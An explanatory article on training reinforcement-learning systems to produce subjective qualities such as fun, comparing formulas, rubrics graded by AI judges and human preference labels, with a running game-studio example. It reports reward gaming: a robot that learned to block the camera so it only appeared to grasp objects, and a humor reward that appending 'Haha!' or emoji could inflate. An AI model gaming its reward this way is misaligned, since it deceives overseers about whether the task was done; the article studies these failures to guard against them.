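# Using human labels to define subjective qualities such as fun in reinforcement learning

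## How labels can stand in for a missing reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system tries something, a program gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring results more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the rule that produces it the reward function. They call the system being trained the policy, because it is a rule for choosing what to do or say in a given situation. Chess programs, robot controllers and chatbots are all examples of policies.

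A reward function for chess takes one line to write because the rules determine who has won. Nobody can write such a line for whether a joke is funny, a picture is beautiful or a game is fun. The usual solution is to collect people's judgments of what the policy produces, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use the predictions as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is best known for training chatbots, but the work that established it used simulated robots and old video games.

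### Why training needs a number

A policy in training produces many outputs, most of them poor at first. To determine which outputs to make more likely, and by how much, the learning algorithm needs a score for each one on a common scale, and it can't update the policy from an output that has no score.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Whether or not fun meets those conditions, someone has to supply the reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves this to the user, who must define a reward that encourages the desired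 behaviour.

Suppose a game studio wants a program that generates fun levels. Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues (2020) showed in *PCGRL* how to turn a level generator into a policy. Each level starts as a random grid of tiles. At each step the policy may change a tile, and a program rewards the change if it brings the level closer to a goal. For dungeons in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*, the goal was a level with exactly one player, one key and one door. The player had to need at least 16 steps to reach the key and then the door, and every enemy had to start more than three tiles from the player. For the crate-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, a search program tried to solve each level, and the goal was a solution of at least 18 steps.

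A program can check all of these conditions, and it has to check them fast because Khalifa and colleagues trained each generator for 100 million frames, far more than people could judge one at a time. The studio team could use the same set-up to generate levels that a player can finish. But none of the conditions measures fun, so a level can meet them all and still be boring.

### Recognising fun without a formula

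Theories of fun agree on some points, such as the importance of challenge, but Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis pointed out in *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros* that none of them is quantitative, so a program cannot use them to grade a level. The researchers asked players instead. They took a public-domain clone of the game and varied four settings (the number, width and spread of the gaps, and whether the level switches direction), which gave 16 kinds of level. Over the internet, 120 people each played a pair of levels in both orders. After each pair, they reported which level had been more fun, or that both or neither had been.

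In 161 of the 240 pairs, the players said one level was more fun than the other. A very small neural network, given data on the level and on how the person had played it, predicted these preferences with 69% accuracy. It predicted which level was more challenging with 78% accuracy and which was more frustrating with 89%. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The action that correlated most strongly with fun was kicking turtle shells, which can set off a long chain of collisions. Pedersen and colleagues knew of no established theory of fun that included anything like it.

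The result was worse for level generation, because a generator controls only the four settings. None of them correlated with fun, and the team could not reliably predict fun from them. The network relied heavily on how people played. Pedersen and colleagues still planned to use learned models like this as the objective for generating levels, once they had better ones. The studio team plans to do the same.

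In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a formula for fun. They invented or adapted 121 two-player games similar to tic-tac-toe and asked 246 people to judge how much fun each would be from its rules and a picture of the empty board. Games with large boards tended to be rated highly, but many games on a ten-by-ten board were rated below average, and the highest-rated game used a five-by-five board on which the first player to get three in a row loses. The researchers then simulated novice play of each game and computed how balanced it was, how much it rewarded thinking, and how long it lasted. A formula combining these three measures explained 57% of the variation in the average ratings. Because the ratings were noisy, no formula could be expected to explain more than about 60%.

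A formula for fun is possible in a narrow family of games and for the fun that people expect before they play. But Collins and colleagues needed human ratings first, to set the formula's weights and to find out whether its three features were the right ones.

Language models can now write whole games from a prompt, but programs still can't reliably check whether players will like them. For *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of such games, 63 people played 979 AI-generated versions and gave 11,794 ratings of how close each came in quality to a commercial game of the same type. An AI agent also tested every version against a checklist of 41 functions. The correlation between checklist scores and human ratings was only 0.174, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In an experiment on 15 games, a language model revised its own work over several rounds using the checklist reports. The checklist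 scores rose by about four points out of a hundred, but the human ratings fell by about three. When the model used players' scores and comments instead, the human ratings rose by about five. The ratings measured overall quality relative to a reference game rather than fun specifically, but the studio team will probably find fun no easier to check automatically.

### From judgments to a reward

The players in these studies could judge an output by looking at it or playing it, which no program could do, but they could not do this 100 million times. RLHF therefore trains a model to predict people's judgments and uses its predictions as the reward.

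The policy produces outputs, and people called raters judge a small part of them. Each recorded judgment is a label. A second model, the reward model, trains on the labels until it can predict how people would judge an output that nobody has labelled. The policy then trains on the reward model's predictions, which cost almost nothing and are unlimited. As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of output, and the raters label some of those as well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the same sequence for language models and includes a separate step that is easy to overlook: choosing a rule for merging the labels when several raters have judged the same output.

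For the studio team, this would mean having players try pairs of generated levels and report which was more fun, perhaps a few thousand times. A reward model would learn from their answers to score any level, and the generator would train to raise that score. The score would be a prediction of what those players would have answered. *AAAWorld* builds a similar model for whole games, but uses it to grade games, not to train a generator. After training on recordings of play and their ratings, its reviewer model scored unseen games to within 7.5 points of people's scores, on average, out of a hundred. Where people clearly rated one version of a game above another, the model ranked them the same way 77% of the time.

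Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used human feedback to train a program called TAMER to play *Tetris*. Nine people watched it play and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program modelled their signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game, it cleared about 66 lines a game. This method does not work for systems that need thousands of hours of practice, because a person has to watch the program live.

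### The backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to systems of that size in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train policies for tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, let alone define it.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a policy began by acting at random in a simulated world. Every so often, the software showed a rater two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The rater picked the clip in which better things happened, called a tie, or said they could not tell, in which case the software discarded the pair. Raters compared clips instead of scoring them because the team found that people compared more consistently than they scored. The software used a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn the choices into a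 reward for each moment of behaviour. Practice, labelling and the fitting of the reward model happened at the same time, and labelling continued throughout training because policies learned strange habits when it stopped early.

Most of the experiments tested whether labels could replace a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues took eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, and hid the rewards from the policy. In most of these runs, the raters were contractors who had a short description of each task. They needed three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task. With 700 labels, the policies for the robot tasks did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. With 5,500 labels, the results on the Atari games were mixed. Most policies improved a good deal, but the one for *Q\*bert* never got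 past the first level. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, people had to look at only about 0.1% of what a policy did.

The experiments that matter most for fun had no reward function to hide. Christiano and colleagues taught three behaviours that nobody had written a reward for:

- Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.
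- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- In the driving game *Enduro*, where the normal aim is to overtake, a policy learned to keep level with other cars. It managed this for much of the time after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes of scenery confused it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". It includes a reward function that took two hours to write by hand. The function multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor that increases with its height, the work its joints do and its backward slide, each weighted differently. The robot trained on this function does flip, but OpenAI found its flip much less elegant than the one learned from human labels. The function has no term for elegance, and it is hard to see how one could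 be written.

Christiano and colleagues provided the labels for all three new behaviours and judged the results themselves, including their elegance, offering videos but no measurements. In this experiment, a good backflip was one that a few machine learning researchers preferred. That does no harm when the point is to show that the method works, and most viewers of the videos would probably agree with them, but it is still a choice about whose taste defines success. The written guide for raters contains similar small decisions, such as the rule that having no other cars around is also fine when the task is to keep level with other cars in *Enduro*.

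One robot task, Ant, shows how much the wording of instructions can affect what a policy learns. The benchmark rewards this four-legged robot mainly for moving forward, but the guide told contractors to favor a robot that was standing upright, and to favor the faster one only if both robots or neither was upright. The policy trained on these labels scored higher on the benchmark's own reward than policies trained on artificial labels computed from that reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright, which seems to have given the robot a useful intermediate goal. The benchmark also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. Only one run used human labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The instruction happened to help here, but a different one would also have shaped the learned reward through the contractors' labels.

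### Labels as evidence and labels as definition

A rater might be asked whether a robot landed a backflip upright, or whether the flip was good. Both answers go into the database in the same form, and a reward model can train on either. The two questions differ in what would make an answer wrong.

Whether the robot landed upright is a fact about the simulation, regardless of whether anyone was watching, and the label is evidence of that fact. The simulator tracks the angle of the robot's body, so anyone can check the labels against it, count the mistakes and find out which raters make the most. OpenAI's evaluators made this kind of mistake with a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This helped because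 whether the robot was holding the object didn't depend on what the evaluators thought, and a better view let them judge it more accurately.

No instrument can measure whether a joke is funny, and if everyone who hears it laughs, it is unclear what it would mean for them all to be wrong. Human labels are therefore part of what defines funniness. In training, they provide most of the definition because the reward is based on them.

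Labels can still be wrong in this second case, but one has to specify what they are wrong about. A rater may hit the wrong key, take a question about fun to be about difficulty, or judge a clip that ends before the punchline. Each of these errors produces a label that differs from the one the same rater would have given on a better occasion. Labels can also come from the wrong group of people. If the studio team wants levels that its ordinary customers enjoy but collects labels only from people who race through games for records, the reward will be wrong even if every label is sincere.

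The board game study contains both kinds of judgment. Collins and colleagues asked 246 people to rate how fun the games were and 238 others to estimate how each game was likely to end: a draw, a win for the first player or a win for the second. For 78 of the games, they could work out the result under perfect play, so they could measure how wrong people were and about which games. The estimates accounted for 62% of the variation in those results. The fun ratings could be checked only against other fun ratings. When Collins and colleagues split the raters into two halves and used one half's averages to predict the other's, they could explain 82% of the variation for outcomes and 60% for fun. The lower figure may mean that people are worse at judging fun or that they like different games, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages alone.

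Whether one player enjoyed a level on one occasion also seems to be a fact. A label for fun would then be evidence of that fact, though players may misreport their enjoyment out of politeness or poor memory. But the generator needs a single number for each level. To combine many players' enjoyment into that number, somebody has to decide whose enjoyment counts and for how much, even if every report is accurate.

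Coyne makes a finer distinction, based on the role that raters play. In the first role, raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to label. An error is then any answer the designers would not have given, and they can find errors by labelling some items themselves and comparing. In the second role, raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public. Checking their answers against the designers' would defeat the purpose, and agreement among raters doesn't indicate quality, because representative people can be expected to differ. In both roles, labels define the right answer, but the first relies on the designers' judgment and the second on the public's. In the third role, labels are evidence, either of a plain fact or of what a community thinks. Evidence of what a community thinks falls somewhere between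 definition and evidence of a plain fact, because there is a fact about how the population would answer, which can be estimated well or badly, but one member's answer isn't a mistake just because it is unusual.

The backflip is the clearest case of labels expressing the designers' judgment, since the designers were also the raters. Coyne finds the same role in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. OpenAI hired raters to label its outputs, and the model's developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Coyne complains that most projects never settle which role their raters have, so the raters have to guess whether to apply company policy, common opinion or their own view. Coyne advises splitting a judgment into parts and treating each part according to its role.

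A program can test only some of the complaints that players bring to the studio team. If a player calls a level unfair because one gap is too wide to jump, a program can check that in a second. But if the same player finds the level tedious and another finds it relaxing, there is nothing to test, and the generator will learn to make levels that suit whichever player the team chose to ask.

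## Choosing between a formula, a written rubric and human labels

Labels take time and money, so the studio team should first find out whether a formula or a written rubric would do instead. A formula could compute a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the team wants, such as playing time for fun. A rubric would list the criteria for a good level, and a language model, called an AI judge in this role, would grade every level against it. Either option can score millions of levels without asking players, but someone has to decide in advance what makes a level fun, and the players may not agree.

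### Formulas based on learning

The game designer Raph Koster argued in *A Theory of Fun for Game Design* (2004) that games are fun because players learn their patterns and get better at playing. Programmers like the idea because a program can measure improvement. In 2008 the computer scientists Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber used it to generate whole games. Their program varied the rules of small grid games in which the player moves among red, green and blue things. The rules determined how the things moved, what happened when they collided, and how many points the player needed before time ran out. One set of rules gave a simple version of *Pac-Man*.

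The program in *Automatic Game Design* (Togelius, 2008) scored each set of rules by first playing the game with random moves. If random moves could win, the game received a negative score, since there was nothing to learn. Otherwise, a learning algorithm trained a small neural network to play, and the game's score was the best result the network reached after a fixed amount of training.

Koster, in *Researchers work on procedural fun*, welcomed the experiment but noticed that the highest-scoring games were the easiest to win, whereas fun games would lie somewhere between easy and impossible. The formula makes this likely because it measures how well the network plays at the end rather than how much it has improved, so a game that the network masters at once scores higher than one it is still learning. Togelius found none of the resulting games very interesting and asked whether people would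 find the high-scoring ones more fun. When a reader suggested having people rate the games, Togelius agreed but said this would take a lot of data, and therefore games that people wanted to play.

A later system by Togelius and colleagues, *Mortar* (2026), scores games with a formula based on skill. Each game is played by programs of known relative strength, from one that does nothing to one that searches many moves ahead, and it scores well if they finish in the expected order. The score, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every pair of programs finishes in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Ten people evaluated six of the games for fun, interest, novelty, frustration and ease of understanding. Their preferences generally agreed with tau, but in one comparison they preferred the game with the lower tau. With so few people and games, this is weak evidence for or against the formula.

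Cheng (2026), in *PlayCraft*, measures improvement directly. A language model plays a browser game by looking at the screen and using the controls, for ten rounds of up to a minute each, and remembers what it learned in earlier rounds. A second model reads its reports and revises the game. The aim is for beginners to reach 10–30% of an expert's result and intermediate players 50–70%. After three revisions, Cheng has fresh agents play the original and revised games and computes a learning gain for each:

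learning gain = 100 × (average score in rounds 8–10 − average score in rounds 1–3)

Cheng first divides the scores by the highest score any agent reached in that version of the game, to make versions with different scoring comparable. Across ten games, the revisions raised the average gain from 17.5 to 31.5 for agents of medium ability and from 12.4 to 34.3 for the strongest agents. The gain rose only from 11.0 to 13.7 for the weakest agents.

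A revision can raise this number by making players better at the end or worse at the start. In *Archery Hunting*, the agent originally completed the hunt by walking up to its targets and shooting at full strength. In the revised game, targets retreated behind cover, and early attempts often involved missed shots and long searches, and left the hunt unfinished. The gain for medium agents rose from 8.6 to 27.0. Some people would find the new version absorbing and others annoying, but the gain would be the same.

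No human players took part. Cheng assumes that people learn these games much as the agents do, and says this assumption is unverified. Even if it holds, it would show only that people improve at the revised games. Concluding that they also enjoy the games more requires assuming that Koster was right about these games and players.

In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did ask people how much they enjoyed playing against computer opponents in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, though they asked only six. They had trained the opponents with hand-written rewards for particular styles, such as keeping a distance or staying in the air. The rewards produced the intended behavior. Opponents with a bonus for special moves performed 156% more of them than an earlier system, compared with 64% more for the same network without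 the bonus. A language model then picked opponents to suit each player, and the players enjoyed these matches more than matches against randomly picked opponents. But both sets of opponents came from the same collection, so the comparison tests how the opponents were picked and doesn't show whether the hand-written rewards made them more enjoyable.

The best-supported formula for fun is still the one from Collins and colleagues, who fitted it to people's ratings of new board games. It may not carry over to other games and raters. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people invented board games and rated how fun they would be. These ratings had almost no relation to the fun predicted by the same model of novice play. The mismatch may not be due to a flaw in the formula, since people may be biased towards their own inventions and most expected theirs to be fun.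 But a studio would also apply the formula to games that nobody had rated when its weights were set.

### Simulated players

A single formula applies the same idea of fun to everyone. In *PREFER*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to account for differences in taste by giving language models five personas, including a Thrill Seeker, a Narrative Architect and a Social Lubricator. Each persona played card games. A model with the same persona then graded the record of play on 12 aspects of the experience, such as mastery, curiosity and emotional challenge, which the researchers adapted from questionnaires for human players. Separately, it rated from 1 to 10 how much the persona would want to play again.

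Chai and colleagues fitted a linear model for each persona to these pairs of grades and ratings, to estimate how much a one-point change in each aspect would change the rating. Their system picks an aspect with a large weight, proposes a rule change to move it in the right direction, and has the persona play the new version. In a pilot with the card game *Crazy Eights*, the system tried to adjust the level of challenge to suit the Thrill Seeker. Its first change, revealing a player's hand after a long run of drawing cards, made no difference. It then limited players to three draws and let them choose between stopping and risking another card, after which the Thrill Seeker's rating rose from 2 to 6.

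Results like this were rare in the main experiment, which covered 30 games and all five personas. The average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.33, which is 9.2% above the best competing method. On this scale, 3 means "unlikely to replay" and 5 means neutral or mixed. Of the 150 combinations of game and persona, 39 improved, four got worse and 107 stayed the same. In 47 of the 107, the system found no revision that passed its checks, so it kept the old rules. In the other 60, it changed the rules but the rating stayed the same. The Thrill Seeker gained 1.17 points on average and the Narrative Architect only 0.07, perhaps because small rule changes can add risk more easily than a story.

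Every player and rater in these experiments was a language model, and the models disagreed about identical evidence. When two models without personas rated the same 13–0 win in the card game *Authors*, one gave it a 7 for its smooth progress and the other gave it a 2 for its lack of challenge. A person might hold either view, but the study doesn't show how many people do.

Models also favor some tastes over others. Chai and colleagues measured how closely five models without personas matched each persona in how they weighed the 12 aspects. All five resembled the Social Lubricator least, with shares of 8–13%, where an even split would give 20%. A studio that used one of these models as its only playtester might undervalue games that people play to spend time with others.

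*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), which compares models' fun ratings with people's for 121 board games, gives another reason for caution. More sophisticated models did not consistently agree better with people about fun, although the trend was steadier for predictions of who would win. For some games, people's ratings formed two clusters, so an average would describe hardly anyone.

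### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can include much more than a formula because its criteria only have to make sense to a reader. An AI judge can use the criterion "The ending is surprising but fair", though nobody could program it. It is unclear how much of people's taste a rubric would still miss after someone had written down everything they could. The checklist in *AAAWorld* barely tracked players' ratings, but it covered only whether the functions of a game worked, so it provides little evidence about what a better rubric could do.

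Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this using 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts from seven domains: code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. They used found judgments, meaning choices that people had already made for their own reasons, rather than asking anyone for labels. These included decisions by gatekeepers such as patent examiners, selections by editors and prize juries, and crowd votes such as upvotes for jokes on Reddit. The team used these judgments to build 42 tasks in which a model has to predict which texts people favored.

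For each task, Spangher and colleagues trained models on three kinds of information:

- The program-based model receives only the results of checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change breaks a test.
- The rubric-based model can also use an AI judge's scores on written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbling.
- The full model trains on the texts and the judgments themselves, along with the scores.

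Spangher and colleagues used several algorithms to generate the criteria instead of writing them by hand, for example by showing a language model texts with their labels and asking what distinguished the favored ones. They then measured how often each trained model ranked a favored text above one that people had passed over, where guessing gives 0.5.

They call the difference between the program-based and rubric-based models the verifiability gap: preferences that people can put into words but programs cannot check. The difference between the rubric-based and full models is the articulability gap: preferences that a model can learn from examples but that the written criteria miss. To compare tasks, they calculate what share of the full model's advantage over guessing the rubric achieves:

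articulable share = (rubric-based score − 0.5) / (full model's score − 0.5)

For upvotes on Reddit short stories, the rubric-based model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, the rubric-based model therefore achieved 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap.

In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the rubrics captured at least 85% of the predictable preference, although individual coding tasks had gaps of up to 28%. In humor, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. They captured about 85% for upvotes on Reddit's joke forum, although the researchers had expected humor to be among the hardest domains to put into words. Across the humor tasks, programs captured only 34% of what the rubrics did, the lowest figure of the seven domains. Unlike a program, an AI judge can recognise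 a misdirection followed by a reveal if the rubric includes that criterion.

One of the strongest criteria for jokes was how likely people were to share them. This criterion explains little about why a joke is funny, and a judge applying it is mostly guessing how people voted. A language model trained on much of the internet may guess well, and Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. A studio with a new kind of game could not count on a judge having this background knowledge.

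The articulability gap also varied with who did the judging. Spangher and colleagues found none for best-of lists of fiction, which experts compile, but a gap of 43% for stories rated by crowds. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. A rubric might therefore work for a studio that wants to please a prize jury but fail for one that wants to please its customers.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether better rubrics would close the gap with the full model. On the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the rubric score from 0.607 to 0.665. They estimated that searching for more criteria would raise it to at most 0.668, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered from how often new ones turn up. Across tasks, they estimated that better wording would add at most 0.05 and a better judge at most 0.031.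 They also corrected the full model for cues unrelated to quality, which lowered its score on the stories by 0.05, towards a projected limit of 0.73, and so narrowed the gap without closing it.

What the rubric leaves out affects which texts win. When the rubric-based model and the full model picked different stories for the same prompt, readers had favored the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the other. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1. The two models also disagreed about stories written by language models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric-based model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff, while the full model chose a first-person account with no dialogue. Across more than 7,000 generated stories, the rubric-based model favored escalation and payoff, and the full model favored rhythm,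 subtext and voice. A policy trained on the rubric would probably drift towards stories with escalation and payoff, but Spangher and colleagues did not train one. They also had no human judgments of the generated stories to settle which model was right.

The articulability gap is what remains after Spangher and colleagues have ruled out the other explanations they could test. They don't claim to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge, things people know but cannot state. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might do better than their algorithms. Upvotes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a story can collect more of them just because more people happen to see it, and the researchers acknowledge that citations measure attention. They looked for such effects and corrected for those they found, but the full model may still have learned some. Part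 of the 43% could therefore be popularity that a studio would not want in its reward. The same problem arises whenever a team uses clicks or reactions as labels.

A team can also train an AI judge on human labels instead of giving it a fixed rubric. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better of two story continuations for more than 4,000 pairs. They then showed each pair to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, in both orders. It chose the same story both times and agreed with the screenwriter for only about 1,400 pairs. Li and colleagues then trained their own judge, which writes an analysis before it chooses. It agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They report that stories from a policy trained on this judge's verdicts were better overall than Gemini's. This is a good result for AI judges,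 but it required thousands of human labels. They also added training pairs on which several language models agreed, which probably taught the judge little about cases where screenwriters and language models differ.

### A humor reward that nonsense could pass

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) aimed to train a chatbot to be good-humored in ordinary conversation without live human judges. In each simulated session, the chatbot and a second language model worked on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. The second model sometimes teased, joked or complained. The chatbot was told to reply naturally but was never told to be funny.

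Larson's first candidate reward was a formula for surprise. A model predicted an ordinary reply and then a reply with a twist. A program converted both predictions and the policy's actual reply into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the distances between them. To pass, the reply had to be far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the twist. This is a reasonable account of wit, because a witty remark breaks an expectation and still makes sense.

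Larson tested the formula on 50 witty replies and 50 replies with their words shuffled. It passed 12 of the witty replies and 13 of the shuffled ones. Shuffled text is also surprising, and it keeps enough of the right words to stay near the topic. Larson then added a measure of fluency, which separated shuffled from real replies perfectly on this set. A later version that combined surprise and fluency rejected the nonsense but also some witty replies, and Larson abandoned it after it failed wider checks.

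The reward that Larson adopted included a simulated audience, a language model that continued the conversation as the other speaker. The reward rose with the probability that this model's next message would begin with laughter. This was easy to manipulate. Adding "Haha!" to the end of the policy's reply raised the predicted probability of laughter almost 600-fold on average (6.36 on Larson's logarithmic scale), whatever the reply was about, while adding "Okay." had no effect.

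Larson's first fix deleted laughter from the policy's messages before the audience model read them. But laughter from the conversation partner also raised the policy's score, so the next version deleted it from both sides. This worked for every expression on the list, including "lol" and "hahaha". It missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still raised the score nearly as much as "Haha!" once had, and it only partly removed the effect of "(laughs)". Larson found these weaknesses by testing for them, and the policy showed no sign of exploiting them. A policy trained for longer might well do so, because the learning algorithm can find any easy way to raise the score.

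The final policy did improve on the overall measure that Larson used for evaluation:

score = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures repetition, T is the audience's predicted amusement, and B is 0 if any reply breaks the format rules and 1 otherwise. T ranges from 0 to 1, so predicted amusement can raise the score by at most half, while a single formatting error reduces it to zero. In 1,000 sessions, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and sessions scoring zero fell from 184 to 110. Predicted amusement had the largest weight in training but rose by only 0.0092, below the target of 0.015 that Larson had set in advance. Two repeats of the evaluation also missed the target. The policy mostly learned to avoid mistakes. No people rated the conversations, so it is unknown whether the policy became funnier.

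Human labels for a different task didn't solve the problem either. Larson trained another scorer on people's ratings of captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon contest. It learned to rank new captions, but it tended to rank conversations in the reverse order of the audience model. Larson reviewed some of the disagreements and usually preferred the audience model's choice. That is one person's opinion, but there is no reason to expect a good cartoon caption to also be a good reply to a frustrated colleague.

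### When each option is reasonable

The studio team can start by separating out the requirements that a program can check. If a level must be winnable, a program should test that, because asking players would only add mistakes. Formulas based on learning are also useful at the extremes, for discarding levels that random button presses can win or that no simulated player gets better at. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes human evaluation as necessary once a claim goes beyond formal validity to qualities such as pacing or enjoyment.

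For everything else, the team should write the best rubric it can and compare it with a small set of human labels. A few hundred pairs of levels would be enough to start. The team asks its target players which level in each pair was more fun, and has an AI judge grade the same levels using the rubric, without seeing the players' answers. The team should then compare how often the judge agrees with players to how often players agree with each other. A judge that agrees with players on 68% of pairs is doing about as well as another player would if players agree with each other on 70%, but it is missing a lot if they agree on 90%.

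When the judge comes close, the rubric has advantages over labels. It costs little to apply, so the team can grade every level. Anyone can read it and object to a criterion, and the team can change one line without recruiting players again. The same written standard applies to every level, although the team has to check that the judge applies it consistently. Larson found that the audience model sometimes gave the same conversation different scores, and Gemini's verdicts on stories could depend on which story came first.

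Next, the team should try to raise the judge's grades without improving the levels. It can scramble the layouts, or add superficial features that the rubric mentions, and see whether the grades rise. Larson's tests of this kind needed no human raters. Shuffled replies revealed the flaw in the surprise formula before Larson used it in training, but the first two of the three training runs still relied on an audience score that the partner's laughter could raise. The team also has to repeat the comparison with players after training, because the policy will produce levels unlike any in the first set. Its score may rise while the levels get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

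If the judge performs much worse than the players, or approves scrambled levels, the team needs human labels for what the rubric misses. It can keep the program's checks and the criteria that worked, and train a reward model on players' choices for the rest. Simulated players such as those in *PREFER* can suggest changes worth trying, but the team shouldn't train the generator on their ratings until someone has compared them with real players.

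This comparison assumes that players' taste is the right standard. But a studio may want its levels to have a house style, even one that many players would not choose. In that case, a rubric written by the studio's designers is a direct statement of what the studio wants, and players disagreeing with the rubric is not evidence that it is wrong.

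## Designing the labelling task: what raters see and how they answer

Suppose the rubric misses much of what players enjoy, and the studio team decides to collect labels. The team has to word a question, decide when players answer it, choose an answer format and pick the levels to show. The generator will learn only from the answers, so its reward will omit anything the question leaves out or the players never see.

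### Wording the question

The team could ask players which of two levels was more fun, which was more engaging, or which they would play again. Suppose a player has just tried a long climb over narrow ledges, which took her 30 attempts and which she couldn't stop playing, and a short run with plenty of turtle shells to kick. She might call the run more fun and the climb more engaging. A clever puzzle might be more fun than either, but she would have no reason to play it again once she had solved it. A generator trained on answers about engagement would probably come to produce levels that are hard to stop playing, and one trained on answers about replaying would probably come to produce short levels that play differently each time.

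The team can find out how much the choice of question matters by asking all three about the same hundred pairs. If the answers nearly always agree, any of the questions will do, but they may well differ. When Pedersen and colleagues asked separately about fun, challenge and frustration, their network predicted the answers about frustration much better than those about fun.

Another option is to split a vague word into parts. *Your Gameplay Says It All* (Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues, 2019) surveyed players of Ubisoft's online shooter *The Division* about four qualities: competence (a sense of mastery), autonomy (freedom to make meaningful choices), relatedness (connection with others) and presence (the feeling of being in the game's world). Players answered 24 items, each on a five-point scale. The study then used records of how 298 people had played to train models to predict which of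 two players had reported more of each quality. The better type of model was right about 80% of the time on average.

Designers can use separate answers like these to see what to change, but somebody still has to decide how to weight autonomy against competence before a generator can train on the answers. The players also filled in the survey once, separately from playing, so their answers describe a general attitude to the game. The studio team needs to know about particular levels, and few players would answer 24 questions after each one.

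Instructions can narrow a question further. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in a clip and to ignore how the policy had got there, such as how many lives it had left. This makes sense because their reward model also received only the clip, and couldn't have learned from labels that depended on anything else. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, they told contractors that staying at a middling distance throughout was better than being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. The studio team faces a similar choice between a level that is pleasant throughout and one with a dull stretch and a brilliant ending. The team should tell players which to prefer, unless it wants to learn how players themselves weigh the two.

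### Playing, watching and waiting

Watching clips takes much less time than playing levels. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so one person could judge at least 700 pairs of clips in an hour. If a level takes two minutes to play, the same person could play and compare only about 15 pairs of levels in an hour.

A viewer judges someone else's experience. The same level can look effortless when an expert plays it and miserable when a beginner does, and Pedersen and colleagues could predict fun only when they knew how the person had played. A viewer also can't feel whether the jump control responds properly. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging any clips, because short clips often didn't show what the game was about. Playing first teaches raters the rules, but they are still judging how well someone plays,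 which is easier to see than how much fun that person is having.

Clip length matters too. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip. They suspect that short clips of *Q\*bert* were confusing, which might explain why the policy trained on that game never got past the first level. A two-second clip might show the studio team that a jump is impossible, but it can't show whether the level is well paced.

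Players can also report their feelings moment by moment. *Towards General Models of Player Experience* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) used 995 two-minute sessions from nine simple games, each with a continuous trace of the player's arousal, meaning how stirred up the player felt. The researchers averaged each trace over three-second windows and shifted it by a second to allow for reaction time. Their models predicted whether arousal was higher or lower than earlier in the session with up to 74% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A trace like this could show the studio team which part of a level stirs players up, but the team would still have to ask whether players enjoyed it, because a player who is furious about an unfair trap is also aroused.

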